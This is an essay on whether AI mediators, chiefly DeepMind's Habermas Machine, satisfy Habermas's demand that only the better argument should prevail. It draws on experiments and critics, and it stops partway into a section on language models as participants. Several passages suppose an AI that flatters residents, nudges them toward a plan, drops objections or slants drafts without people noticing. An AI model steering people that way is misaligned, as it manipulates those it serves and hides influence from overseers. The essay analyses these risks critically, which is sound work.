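# Do AI deliberation tools meet Habermas's demand that only the better argument should prevail?

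## What Habermas's presuppositions require

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist, best known for his account of what people commit themselves to when they argue. He held that anyone who seriously tries to convince another person has to assume that the discussion is open to everyone with something relevant to say, that the speakers mean what they say, and that only the quality of the reasons settles the matter. These assumptions are called the presuppositions of argumentation. Theorists of deliberative democracy, who believe political decisions get their legitimacy from public reasoning as well as from votes, have long used them to judge parliaments, citizens' assemblies and public consultations.

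Some of those consultations now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise, moderate or argue. A model that summarises condenses what participants wrote, for officials or for one another. A model that moderates manages the exchange by hiding abusive posts, grouping comments by theme, posing follow-up questions, or drafting wording for people to accept or amend. A model that argues gives a participant reasons for or against a proposal. An AI mediator is a system that stands between participants, drafting, summarising or moderating what passes among them. One example is the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind that drafts group statements it predicts participants will endorse.

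Suppose a town council wants to close its high street to cars, and eight hundred residents write in. A model summarises the submissions in two pages, sorts the replies to that summary, and discusses the plan with any resident who wants to. Support for the closure rises from 50 to 70 per cent during the consultation. The same rise could have occurred because residents learned that the buses would still run, because the summary omitted the pharmacist's objection about deliveries, or because the chatbot flattered everyone and then nudged them towards the plan.

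The council cannot tell from the figure whether the better argument won. Two of Habermas's presuppositions directly concern this question. The non-coercion presupposition is that no force operates in the discussion except that of the better argument. The motivation presupposition is that only a concern for the better argument moves the participants.

### Two ways of using words on other people

Both presuppositions rest on a distinction between two kinds of social action: communicative action, in which people use speech to reach an understanding that others accept for reasons, and strategic action, in which they influence others to achieve their own ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates the difference with a snowbound country road. Neighbours talk, discover that they all want the road clear, and agree that taking turns is the best way to do it. A rich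 recluse gets the same road cleared by hinting to the mayor that a campaign donation may not arrive. The neighbours cooperate because the arrangement seems reasonable to them, while the mayor cooperates because of the donation.

Threats and bribes are easy to recognise, but strategic action can also look just like honest argument. Finlayson and Rees, in *Jürgen Habermas*, describe a latent form in which speakers use language normally and let their listeners believe, wrongly, that mutual understanding is the aim. Habermas tended to write as if all strategic action were egocentric, an assumption that Finlayson and Rees report many critics reject. The critics have a point that matters for consultation software, because an official who uses a model to steer a quarrelling town towards peace, purely for the town's good, still acts strategically if the steering, rather than the reasons offered,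 brings residents to agree.

A listener can reject what a communicative speaker offers. A resident might write that the council should close the high street because children will be safer. A neighbour can answer that this is false, because the cars will speed down the next road instead. The neighbour can also object that the council has no right to put one street's children ahead of another's, or that the resident is insincere and just wants quiet under the bedroom window. These objections challenge what Habermas calls validity claims, which are implicit claims to truth, normative rightness and sincerity. On his account, every utterance raises all three and carries an implicit guarantee that the speaker could give reasons if asked. Finlayson and Rees doubt that Habermas ever showed why there should be exactly three, and treat the number as an assumption on which other things depend. The requirements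 concerning force and motive do not depend on it.

Sincerity works differently from truth and rightness. Argument alone cannot establish it; listeners have to compare what a speaker says with what the speaker does. The older of two entries on Habermas in the same reference work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, gives the example of a son who professes to care deeply about his parents and never pays them any attention. (Whether a language model can raise a validity claim at all, sincere or otherwise, is a dispute of its own.)

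People usually let each other's claims go unchallenged. When a challenge persists, they can switch to what Habermas calls discourse, speech explicitly aimed at reaching reasoned agreement on the disputed claim. This is much narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. Eight hundred residents ticking "for" or "against" do not begin to engage in discourse, however high the turnout, until one of them has to answer the pharmacist.

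Habermas gives discourse this importance because he ties the validity of norms to it. His discourse principle (D) holds that a norm can claim validity only if everyone it concerns could accept it in practical discourse, meaning argument about what people ought to do. In *Communicative Ethics*, an extract from *The Inclusion of the Other*, Habermas (1998) uses "accept" to mean agree for epistemic reasons, the kind that bear on whether the norm is right. This excludes a contract that each side signs because it suits that side. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that (D) works mainly by exposing norms that fail its test. Agreement reached in good conditions is evidence that a norm is valid, but does not by itself make it valid. By this standard, the council's 70 per cent is not yet strong evidence of validity.

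### The lists

Habermas never drew up a complete list of the presuppositions. The handiest short statement is the one in *The Inclusion of the Other*, which picks out four features of argumentation as the most important:

1. The discussion leaves out nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. Participants mean what they say.
4. Communication is free from external and internal coercion, so that the better reasons alone motivate each participant's "yes" or "no".

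External coercion is pressure from outside a person, such as a threat or dependence on somebody who is listening. Internal coercion is distortion within a person, such as fear or self-deception. For example, a resident whose sister designed the new street plan may have talked herself into thinking it is good for the town. If so, her "yes" does not come from the reasons, even though nobody pressured her. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from a 2005 text, Habermas treated self-deception as a matter of sincerity and described coercion as something that can occur in the process and procedures of a discourse. That wording suits software better, because a badly designed procedure can coerce people without anyone making a threat.

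An earlier list, from 1983, came from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Finlayson and Rees present it as three rules. Everyone able to speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using those rights.

The two lists overlap, but Alexy's third rule protects participants' freedom to speak, while the fourth feature in the 1998 list protects their freedom to decide whether to say "yes" or "no". A chatbot that let residents say anything they liked, then used an invented deadline to hurry them into agreeing, would break none of Alexy's rules but would violate the fourth feature. An evaluation that only counted who got to speak would miss that violation.

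The best-known formulation is older still and comes from the first volume of Habermas's main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Habermas writes that people who argue must presuppose that the structure of their communication excludes all force except that of the better argument, whether the force arises inside the process or acts on it from outside. In the same sentence, he adds in parentheses that this structure thereby also excludes every motive except a cooperative search for truth, which makes the presupposition about motives a consequence of the one about force.

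That sentence belongs to an analysis of argument at three levels. As a product, an argument is a set of reasons for a conclusion. As a procedure, it is a contest in which each side has to meet the other's challenges. As a process, it is communication between people, and the exclusion of force belongs to this level. *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power* (Goodnight, 2003) quotes the passage in which Habermas gives each level its own aim: the product should ground a claim, the procedure should end a dispute in rationally motivated agreement, and the process should convince a universal audience.

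The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the levels depend on one another. Few arguments about real questions are deductive proofs, so their strength depends on how well people have considered the relevant information and the possible objections. Objections come out only under a procedure of fairly severe criticism, which requires participants who are free to criticize. Nobody can therefore identify the better argument just by reading it. The council's two-page summary might contain only sound reasoning and still not present the better argument, if nobody raised the objection that would have defeated it.

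### Force without bad motives, and the reverse

Habermas's non-coercion presupposition concerns the process and his motivation presupposition concerns the participants, and either can fail while the other holds. It is therefore too quick to conclude, as his "so that" in the fourth feature and the parenthesis of 1981 suggest, that good motives follow once coercion is gone.

Suppose the residents meet in the town hall. They all want to find the best plan and would change sides for a good reason. But the mayor has told the clerk at the sound desk to cut the microphone whenever anyone mentions ambulance delays. The motivation presupposition holds for everyone taking part in the argument, but the non-coercion presupposition fails. The residents may never find out, because the cuts seem to them like an equipment fault.

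Suppose the meeting is held again without the clerk. Everyone can speak for as long as they like, nobody threatens anybody, and the ambulance figures are on the screen. The shopkeepers admit they have come to protect their parking spaces. They listen politely, but no argument will change their votes. Many of the other residents want to be home by nine and side with whoever seems to be ahead. Nobody at this meeting is forced, but almost nobody is moved by concern for the better argument.

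A council would need to detect these failures in different ways. It would detect the microphone failure by examining what the procedure blocked and who controlled it. It would detect the shopkeepers' failure by examining whether a stronger reason ever shifted them more than a weaker one. Repairing the sound desk would not fix the problem in the shopkeepers' meeting.

Internal coercion can be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in the better argument. A resident who dreads her neighbours' contempt may care only about the better argument and still be unable to follow it. On Habermas's wording, this violates the requirement of non-coercion, even though it happens inside her head. The shopkeepers, by contrast, are free to follow the argument but want something else. Flattery is harder to classify, because a man who keeps hearing that he is right may lose interest in finding out whether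 he is, or may stay interested but get a false picture of how well his view stands up.

Summarising, moderating and arguing carry different risks. A model that summarises or moderates determines which arguments reach other people, so the first concern is the process. A model that argues acts on a participant's own judgement, which it can influence by means other than reasons, and it can make the participant less willing to hear reasons. In the high-street case one system does all three jobs, so a good result on one is little evidence that it does the others well.

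### Testing real discussions against an ideal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real discourses rarely achieve full inclusion, equality and non-coercion, and nobody can ever establish by observation that they have. Habermas at first called the complete set of conditions the "ideal speech situation" and wrote as though real discussions should come as close to it as possible. He later thought the phrase misleading, because it makes the ideal sound like something people might one day reach. In his mature view, the presuppositions are idealisations that people cannot avoid making while they argue, even though real discussions never fully meet them.

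People who argue cannot avoid these presuppositions, as becomes clear when someone tries to disown one aloud. "We convinced the residents by cutting off the microphone" undermines itself, because cutting off a microphone is not a way of convincing anyone. Habermas calls such a clash between what a speaker says and what the speaker does in saying it a performative self-contradiction. Finlayson and Rees give the philosopher G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining but I don't believe it." They also note that, as Habermas himself accepted, the clash helps to identify the rules of argument but does not justify them.

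An assumption that is always somewhat false can still serve as a test, because people rely on it whenever they treat a result as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they may keep doing so as long as scrutiny of the process reveals no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument, manipulation or self-deception. Habermas describes presuppositions used this way as "standards for a self-correcting learning process". If somebody finds that the council's summary left out the pharmacist, the council has a reason to reopen the question. If nobody finds such a flaw, the result stands, but only for the time being.

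It is also hard to say who should apply the test. According to the same entry, an outside observer can check whether people followed an institution's rules of debate, but the participants must judge whether the arguments faced severe enough criticism. The microphone example shows the opposite weakness, because the residents were engaged and sincere but could not see the sound desk. An AI consultation probably needs both someone with access to the logs and participants who can say whether the summary addressed their point.

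A council can judge how far to trust a result by comparing the consultation with Habermas's ideal. That comparison is a poor guide to whether to use a model at all, because the alternative is a consultation run by people. Human chairs favour confident speakers, and a tired clerk with eight hundred letters may read the first hundred closely and skim the rest. A model could fall well short of Habermas's conditions and still do better than the clerk, which would be a good reason to prefer it. Even then, it might drop enough arguments to spoil the result, so it matters whether an evaluator is comparing the model with the ideal or with people. A model also has a disadvantage compared with people, because tired clerks in different towns overlook different things, while a single model used in fifty towns may overlook the same thing in all of them.

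### What the presupposition leaves alone

*The Inclusion of the Other* applies the demand for non-coercion only to the process of argumentation itself, not to people's relations outside it. Habermas makes this restriction in answer to a charge of circularity. He wants to derive a moral principle from what arguers presuppose, and if the presuppositions already included a moral duty to treat people without coercion, he would be assuming what he set out to prove. So he treats them as rules of a practice that make it possible to justify a statement but carry no direct obligation outside argumentation.

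In the high-street case, a tenant and her landlord may both take part. The presupposition fails if she says "yes" because he is in the room, but it does not require the tenancy to end or the two of them to become equally rich. An anonymous form might remove his influence on her answer without changing the tenancy, which is one reason a mediator between people looks attractive. Likewise, a company's ownership of the model or the council's payment for it is coercion in Habermas's sense only if it affects which arguments get through or what moves people to accept them.

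The standard is therefore easier to meet than it first sounds. It also does not cover what shaped the participants before they joined the discussion, and some of Habermas's most persistent critics have started from that omission.

### Who decides what a good argument is

Some criticisms of Habermas do not concern the two presuppositions themselves. Much of the literature is about his attempt to derive a principle of universalisation, (U), from them. Under (U), a norm is valid if all concerned could freely and jointly accept its consequences for everyone's interests. Finlayson and Rees report that hardly anyone, follower or opponent, thinks the logical derivation succeeds. They also report feminist objections that discourse ethics neglects care and responsibility for particular people, and Amy Allen's charge that its reliance on a theory of modernisation makes it Eurocentric. These are serious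 problems for a universal morality, but a town can leave most of them unresolved if it only wants to know whether someone manipulated its residents.

A different objection, from power, challenges the notion of a "better argument" itself. In a 1984 interview, "The Ethic of Care for the Self as a Practice of Freedom", the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault called the idea of communication free of constraint and coercive effects utopian. He held that power is inherent in communication, so no set of rules can remove it. People always try to direct one another's conduct, he argued, and the sensible aim is to minimize domination.

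Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, made a more practical complaint in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). People can be included in a discussion and still not be heard, because the discussion rewards calm, general and well-ordered speech, in which some people have had far more training than others. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as well. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe went further in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), where she argues that democrats should not aim for rational agreement without exclusion, because any consensus is the temporary result of somebody's hegemony and always excludes something.

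The high-street consultation shows what Young had in mind. An old man sends in three pages about his late wife and the bench outside the bakery where they used to wait for the bus. The summary records only that some residents value public seating, so his point is lost even though nobody threatened him or kept him from taking part.

*Habermas and the force of dialectical argument* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. It objects that Habermas relies on the force of the better argument without discussing the theories of meaning and inference that must support the idea. He usually assumes that words have one meaning and that inference runs from proposition to proposition, but scientists routinely reason with metaphors and analogies, which do not work that way.

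Habermas replies to these objections that people can also argue about any standard for judging arguments. Young's book is a fair example, since it gives reasons, addressed to anybody, why the accepted standards are too narrow, and many deliberative theorists have since widened theirs. Habermas can also say that a critic who tries to convince readers that argument is only power relies on the presupposition he or she is attacking. This reply works against the crude version of that thesis, but it is weaker against Foucault, who wanted to reduce domination and did not deny that some arguments are better than others.

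The reply establishes that people may challenge a standard, but not that those it disadvantages can do so successfully, since they have to argue in the idiom that already counts against them. It also assumes that they can see the standard being applied and have someone to raise it with. In the town hall, the old man can stand up and tell the chair that she has missed the point about the bench. If a model wrote the summary, the standard that reduced his words about his wife to a comment on public seating is somewhere in the model's training and instructions, where he cannot read or challenge it. Habermas's answer holds in an AI consultation only if somebody builds a way for participants like him to do both.

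## The case that AI mediation reduces pressure on participants

The Habermas Machine collects each participant's criticisms of its draft privately and then revises the draft, so the old man with the bench would have had another chance. He could have written, without standing up in front of the town, that "public seating" missed the point.

People who build AI mediators consider that privacy very important. They think much of the pressure in a human discussion comes from the other people in the room, so a mediator can remove it by keeping participants apart while still passing their views between them. The main evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), in which the Google DeepMind team that built the system reports a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

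### How much pressure there is to remove

Groups can silence people without anyone intending it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) observed that once a group starts to lean in one direction, its members become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus. A resident who has seen the ambulance figures may keep them to herself when she notices her neighbours nodding along to the street closure, and her silence makes the consensus look firmer to the next person with a doubt.

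Young's complaint about trained speakers implies that status matters too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, professional and college-educated people often dominate deliberative forums. Kim (2025) explains in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* that critics also fear people with fewer social advantages will defer to those with more.

Well-run forums seem to avoid the worst of this. The best-studied kind is the Deliberative Poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin in the 1990s. Organisers recruit as random a sample of the population as they can and give everyone balanced briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and afterwards. Moderators are trained to keep their opinions to themselves, and nobody asks the participants to agree. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in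 *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, from 21 of these polls. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more uniform, become more extreme, or move towards the views of their more advantaged members. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses two online polls across 32 countries, links changes of opinion to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments.

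Fishkin co-wrote the 2022 study, and surveys taken before and after a discussion cannot show who wanted to say something and kept quiet. Still, these results are a reason not to compare an AI mediator with the worst kind of public meeting, because a Deliberative Poll probably has much less pressure to remove than an open town hall meeting.

In-person Deliberative Polls are expensive. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists travel, venues and facilitator training among the expenses. A town can rarely afford one for a question about its high street, and could never afford one that included every resident.

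Fishkin describes the wider problem as a trilemma. Democrats want political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), mass participation, and deliberation (people think an issue through together), but reforms that achieve two of these tend to sacrifice the third. A referendum on the high street would give everyone an equal vote without requiring anyone to think. An open online forum would let everybody argue, but residents with free time or an organised campaign would dominate it. A randomly selected assembly of forty could deliberate as equals, but the rest of the town would not take part.

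As *Habermolt* (2026) notes, members of the Habermas Machine team have since presented AI mediation as a way to navigate this trilemma. A model that can read every submission might give a whole town conditions closer to those of the forty.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler and colleagues describe their system as a caucus mediator, after the human mediators who meet each party to a dispute privately before proposing something all of them could accept. A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. They take about fifteen minutes over each question, as follows:

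1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write sixteen candidate group statements.
3. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict how much people will like or endorse a text, predicts how each participant would rank the sixteen.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
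5. The participants rate and rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the earlier winner and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
7. The participants choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. Those participants discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups.

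The reward model is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. To train it, the team broke each participant's ranking into pairs of statements, one preferred to the other, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each statement a score for each person. If two statements score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent.

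The score estimates how much a person will agree, not how good the reasons are, although the team also trained the model to predict participants' ratings of quality. A separate and serious objection is that a system built to win endorsement may not serve the better argument.

### A worked election

The voting rule is easier to follow with three statements than with sixteen. Suppose statement A is for closing the high street all week, B is for closing it at weekends, and C is for leaving it open. The reward model predicts that two of the five residents will rank them A, B, C, two will rank them C, B, A, and one will rank them B, A, C.

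If only first preferences counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last with one. If the rule eliminated the weakest candidate and transferred its vote, B would drop out and A would beat C by three to two. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs:

| Contest | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3–2 | B |
| B against C | 3–2 | B |
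| A against C | 3–2 | A |

B wins, because a candidate that beats every rival head to head always wins under the Schulze method. Sometimes no candidate does, because the preferences run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its weakest victory.

The rule has some appeal for anyone worried about pressure, because a ranking records the order of someone's preferences but not how strongly they hold them. The two people who want a full closure gain no advantage from feeling strongly about it, whereas in a meeting they might have worn the others down.

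The Schulze method also copes with near-duplicates, which a language model is likely to produce when asked for sixteen drafts. Suppose the model writes a second version of A, and A's two supporters each rank a different version first. C would then lead on first preferences only because its opponents had split their votes, but B would still beat every other draft under the Schulze method.

But all five rankings are predictions made before anyone has voted, and a small mistake can change the result. If the reward model had predicted A, B, C for the fifth resident, who actually prefers B, then A would have beaten B by three to two and won the election. Participants can correct some errors of this kind when they rank the drafts themselves, but they can choose only among the drafts that the simulation selects.

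The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Members of the team have acknowledged that a reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English or who find it hard to put their views into words. These people often lose out in meetings too, so the model's predictions could give eloquent participants back some of their advantage, and it would be harder to see than in a meeting.

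### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. In every round the other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length.

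A 56–44 split is a modest win, and the human mediators were not professionals. Outside raters, 155 in all, judged the machine's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, which is more relevant to the question of pressure. A human chair who favours the street closure can tilt a summary without meaning to, and everyone then has to argue from that summary. But the raters saw no difference in how fairly the human and machine statements summarised the group or in whether they included the minority view.

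The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. When participants chose between the first draft and the revision, they picked the revision in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the team ran a further experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a machine that had been given the critiques and from one that had not. They preferred the statements from the machine that had been given the critiques. This is encouraging for people like the old man, whose objection would have come at the critique stage.

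Groups also ended up less divided. The team measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average gain amounts to roughly one extra person joining the majority for every five discussions. In the first set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In 60.3 per cent of rounds, participants said that their view had not changed at all.

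In the comparison group, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their divisions did not shrink. Tessler and colleagues call this an unmediated exchange of views, but participants could not reply to each other. The experiment therefore shows that reading the machine's drafts brings people closer than reading one another's opinions does, but it provides little evidence about how the machine compares with a conversation.

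An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation may produce this convergence, whether the mediator is a human or an AI. If they are right, a council could get some of the benefit by having a clerk mediate among five residents, but a clerk could not do the same for eight hundred.

### Whether the minority gets lost

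A mediator that works by majority preference could easily relieve individuals of pressure and still write group statements that favor the majority's views over theirs. To check for this, the team used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" and measured where every opinion and group statement fell on it.

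People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, exactly proportional to their numbers, and 0.36 after the critiques. This is probably because first drafts lean towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

This is good evidence that private critiques have an effect, but the measure is rough. A text's place on the line correlated at only 0.64 with participants' ratings of their own positions. The measure also captures which side a statement leans towards but not which reasons it contains, so a revised statement could move towards the opponents of the closure and still leave out the pharmacist's deliveries.

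Participants tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. That could be because majorities often have better arguments, or because people like to be on the winning side.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from an online recruitment platform. In April and May 2023 the team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, recruited its 200 members to match the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike an ordinary assembly, it had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage.

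Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as before, and agreement again increased. On five of the nine questions, the assembly's opinion shifted in a consistent direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a talk by Tessler and Bakker, reports Tessler saying that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

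The Brexit result suggests that the process does not simply wear people down until they agree, although entrenched opinions resist both pressure and good reasons. The movement on prisons is harder to interpret. Separate groups might have shifted the same way because they found the same arguments convincing, as Habermas would hope, or because the same machine wrote all the drafts.

### Successors to an old model

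The team collected these data in 2023 with a language model that was already a year old. Current models write far better, so the 56 per cent figure is almost no help in predicting how one of them would do against a human mediator. Size was not the only factor, since the small, specially trained reward model did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model.

Other researchers have since used AI mediation in harder settings. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements popular on both sides. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side accepted. The participants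 were already committed to peace and there was no comparison group, but few settings could make meeting face to face more fraught.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares disputes in which either an AI or a human mediator sends messages during the argument. Someone walked away in 26 of 55 disputes with an AI mediator and 29 of 50 with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearer result is that human disputants expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages than before them, which did not happen with human mediators. Anger and fear can keep people from following an argument, so this counts in favour of AI mediation, provided the mediator did not calm people by steering them away from what they were angry about.

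*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Habermas Machine gets agreement by being vague. Simulated readers judged whether each of the Machine's original statements would permit or prohibit particular cases, and a statement counted as ambiguous if the readers disagreed. More ambiguous statements did not win over opponents, and they got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones. This makes it less likely that participants converged because the statements meant different things to different people, although the simulated readers matched human judgements only moderately, with a correlation of 0.48 on the one set of policies where Dong and colleagues checked.

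None of these projects repeats the original comparison with human mediators. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, and no one has shown that the method keeps its advantages at the scale the trilemma calls for. Members of the team have suggested dividing a thousand residents among a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but the pharmacist's objection would have to remain in them through three rounds of drafting by the same machine.

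Scale is also limited because people must still read, write and come back. *Habermolt* proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which would spare participants much of that work. It would also separate them much further from one another, because they would no longer argue even with a machine.

### Nobody to be afraid of

The argument that AI mediation reduces coercion does not depend much on which model drafts the statements. With a caucus mediator, a tenant and her landlord each write their opinions alone, then both read a statement that names neither of them. Because he cannot trace an opinion to her, he cannot punish her for it. This helps even if he would never have punished her, since fear alone may have kept her quiet.

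AI mediation also removes much else that distorts meetings. Nobody can interrupt or talk for twenty minutes. Participants don't know that an opinion comes from a doctor unless the doctor mentions it. The machine rewrites a barrister's paragraph and a bus driver's in the same plain prose, and each has one vote in the election. A resident who dreads her neighbours' contempt can't see their faces while she makes up her mind, so the process reduces some internal coercion as well as external coercion.

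An anonymous questionnaire also shields participants from pressure, but respondents learn nothing from one another. Supporters of AI mediation say it combines the privacy of a secret ballot with some of the exchange of a discussion. Participants find out what others think, respond to it, and see the text change as a result. If this works, it improves on both questionnaires and meetings.

In surveys after the Habermas Machine sessions, participants almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, and most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome.

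The participants who gave these reports were mostly strangers, recruited online, who would never meet again and whose answers decided nothing. None of them had to disagree with someone who had power over them, such as a landlord. The experiments also had no face-to-face group, so they could not measure how much social pressure AI mediation removed. It would plausibly remove a lot in a small town, but that argument rests on how the procedure works rather than on a measured difference.

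Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that comes closest to the missing comparison. Opinions shifted similarly whether participants deliberated under human moderators, in person or by video, or on an automated platform. Participants talked to each other in every condition, so the trial cannot show what happens when people are kept apart.

### Pressure that nobody notices

A survey about pressure can detect only the pressure that people notice, and the residents with the faulty microphones noticed none. A participant who moved towards supporting the closure because every draft slightly favoured it will truthfully answer that nobody pushed them, and the survey will record no pressure.

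Besides the survey, Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements were associated with changes of opinion. For each group, they calculated the fraction of statements that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups that saw more of these statements moved further towards the majority. They found no such relationship. They repeated the test for the citizens' assembly, using statements that leaned towards "agree", and again found no significant link between the statements' slant and the direction in which people moved.

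This is the right kind of test because it measures changes in people's opinions rather than relying on their reports of how they felt. It partly addresses the worry about the shared movement on prisons and asylum. But the estimate for the assembly was positive, at 0.11, with a margin of error that includes both zero and an effect twice that size. The measure also detects only a lean towards one side, so it would miss any influence that a draft exactly in the middle could have through what it puts first or omits.

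A more convincing experiment would randomly assign groups to receive drafts deliberately slanted towards or against a closure, then test whether their opinions follow. Researchers would need to repeat it with current models, since a null result for Chinchilla is weak evidence that a far more persuasive model would have no effect.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they may also have deferred to it for that reason. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. They argue that people's trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, and that the system's apparent objectivity could have affected how participants judged it. Someone who would readily contradict the doctor may hesitate to contradict a text that seems to have no author and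 no interests. If so, participants still face status pressure, some of it from the machine.

The group statement can also bring back the conformity that Sunstein described. People can conform without meeting in person, as long as they can tell which way the group is leaning, and the statement shows them. Keeping critiques private helps, because members can object without social penalty. But a person who reads that "we" broadly favour the closure may still conclude that the argument is over.

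### Nobody to answer to

Separating people also means they no longer have to answer each other's challenges, as Habermas requires. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that half the street's trade arrives by car. In the town hall, somebody would probably ask where that number comes from, and the shopkeeper would have to produce a source or back down. With the Habermas Machine, the other participants see the claim only if it gets into the draft. They can then object, but the objection goes to the machine and the shopkeeper never has to reply. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may therefore produce an ill-informed statement.

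The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues more broadly in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the most valuable democratic work happens through friction between people, because disagreement and emotion help them understand what the others value. He also points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system embeds a narrow idea of deliberation that overstates agreement. According to The GovLab, Tessler himself called the approach "minimally deliberative" and said that hybrid models might preserve more of what happens face to face.

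Pressure and challenge often arrive together. Being asked for evidence in front of the neighbours is unpleasant. Some of that discomfort is fear of looking foolish, which Habermas's standard requires us to remove. The rest comes from discovering that one has no good answer, which is a proper effect of the better argument. A caucus mediator, who talks to each participant separately, removes both the audience and the request for evidence.

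Defenders of AI mediation can fairly reply that ordinary meetings are not full of searching questions either. If Sunstein is right, people often keep their best objections to themselves because everyone is watching. A mediator could also pass on questions, for example by sending the shopkeeper an anonymous request for the source of the figure and then showing the whole group the answer, or the lack of one. The tested version did not do this, but the change would protect the tenant from her landlord while pressing the shopkeeper to answer.

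Tessler and colleagues would embed the machine in a larger deliberative process with carefully selected participants. They accept that people who never meet lose nonverbal cues and the chance to form relationships, and they say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. Keeping people apart does nothing to ensure good faith. Shopkeepers who want to save their parking spaces can exaggerate their opposition to shift the draft in their favour, and with a private mediator no neighbour will be there to notice.

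## The case that a language model cannot be a participant in argument

Residents can ask a chatbot for evidence as often as they like, and unlike the shopkeeper it always replies, but it is less clear that its reply counts as an answer from anyone. A neighbour who says the closure will not hurt trade either believes it or is lying, and the others can remind her next year of what she said. A language model can make the same claim and defend it the same way, but it may not believe anything, and it has no reputation in the town to lose.

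In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Paolo Monti concludes from Habermas's theory that a language model does not really take part in an argument.

### Claims and the worlds behind them

Monti starts from Habermas's view that each of the three validity claims rests on a relation between the speaker and a world. A claim to truth rests on the objective world, which speakers live in and can inspect. A claim to rightness rests on the social world, where speakers live as peers under shared norms. A claim to sincerity rests on the speaker's inner world of beliefs and feelings.

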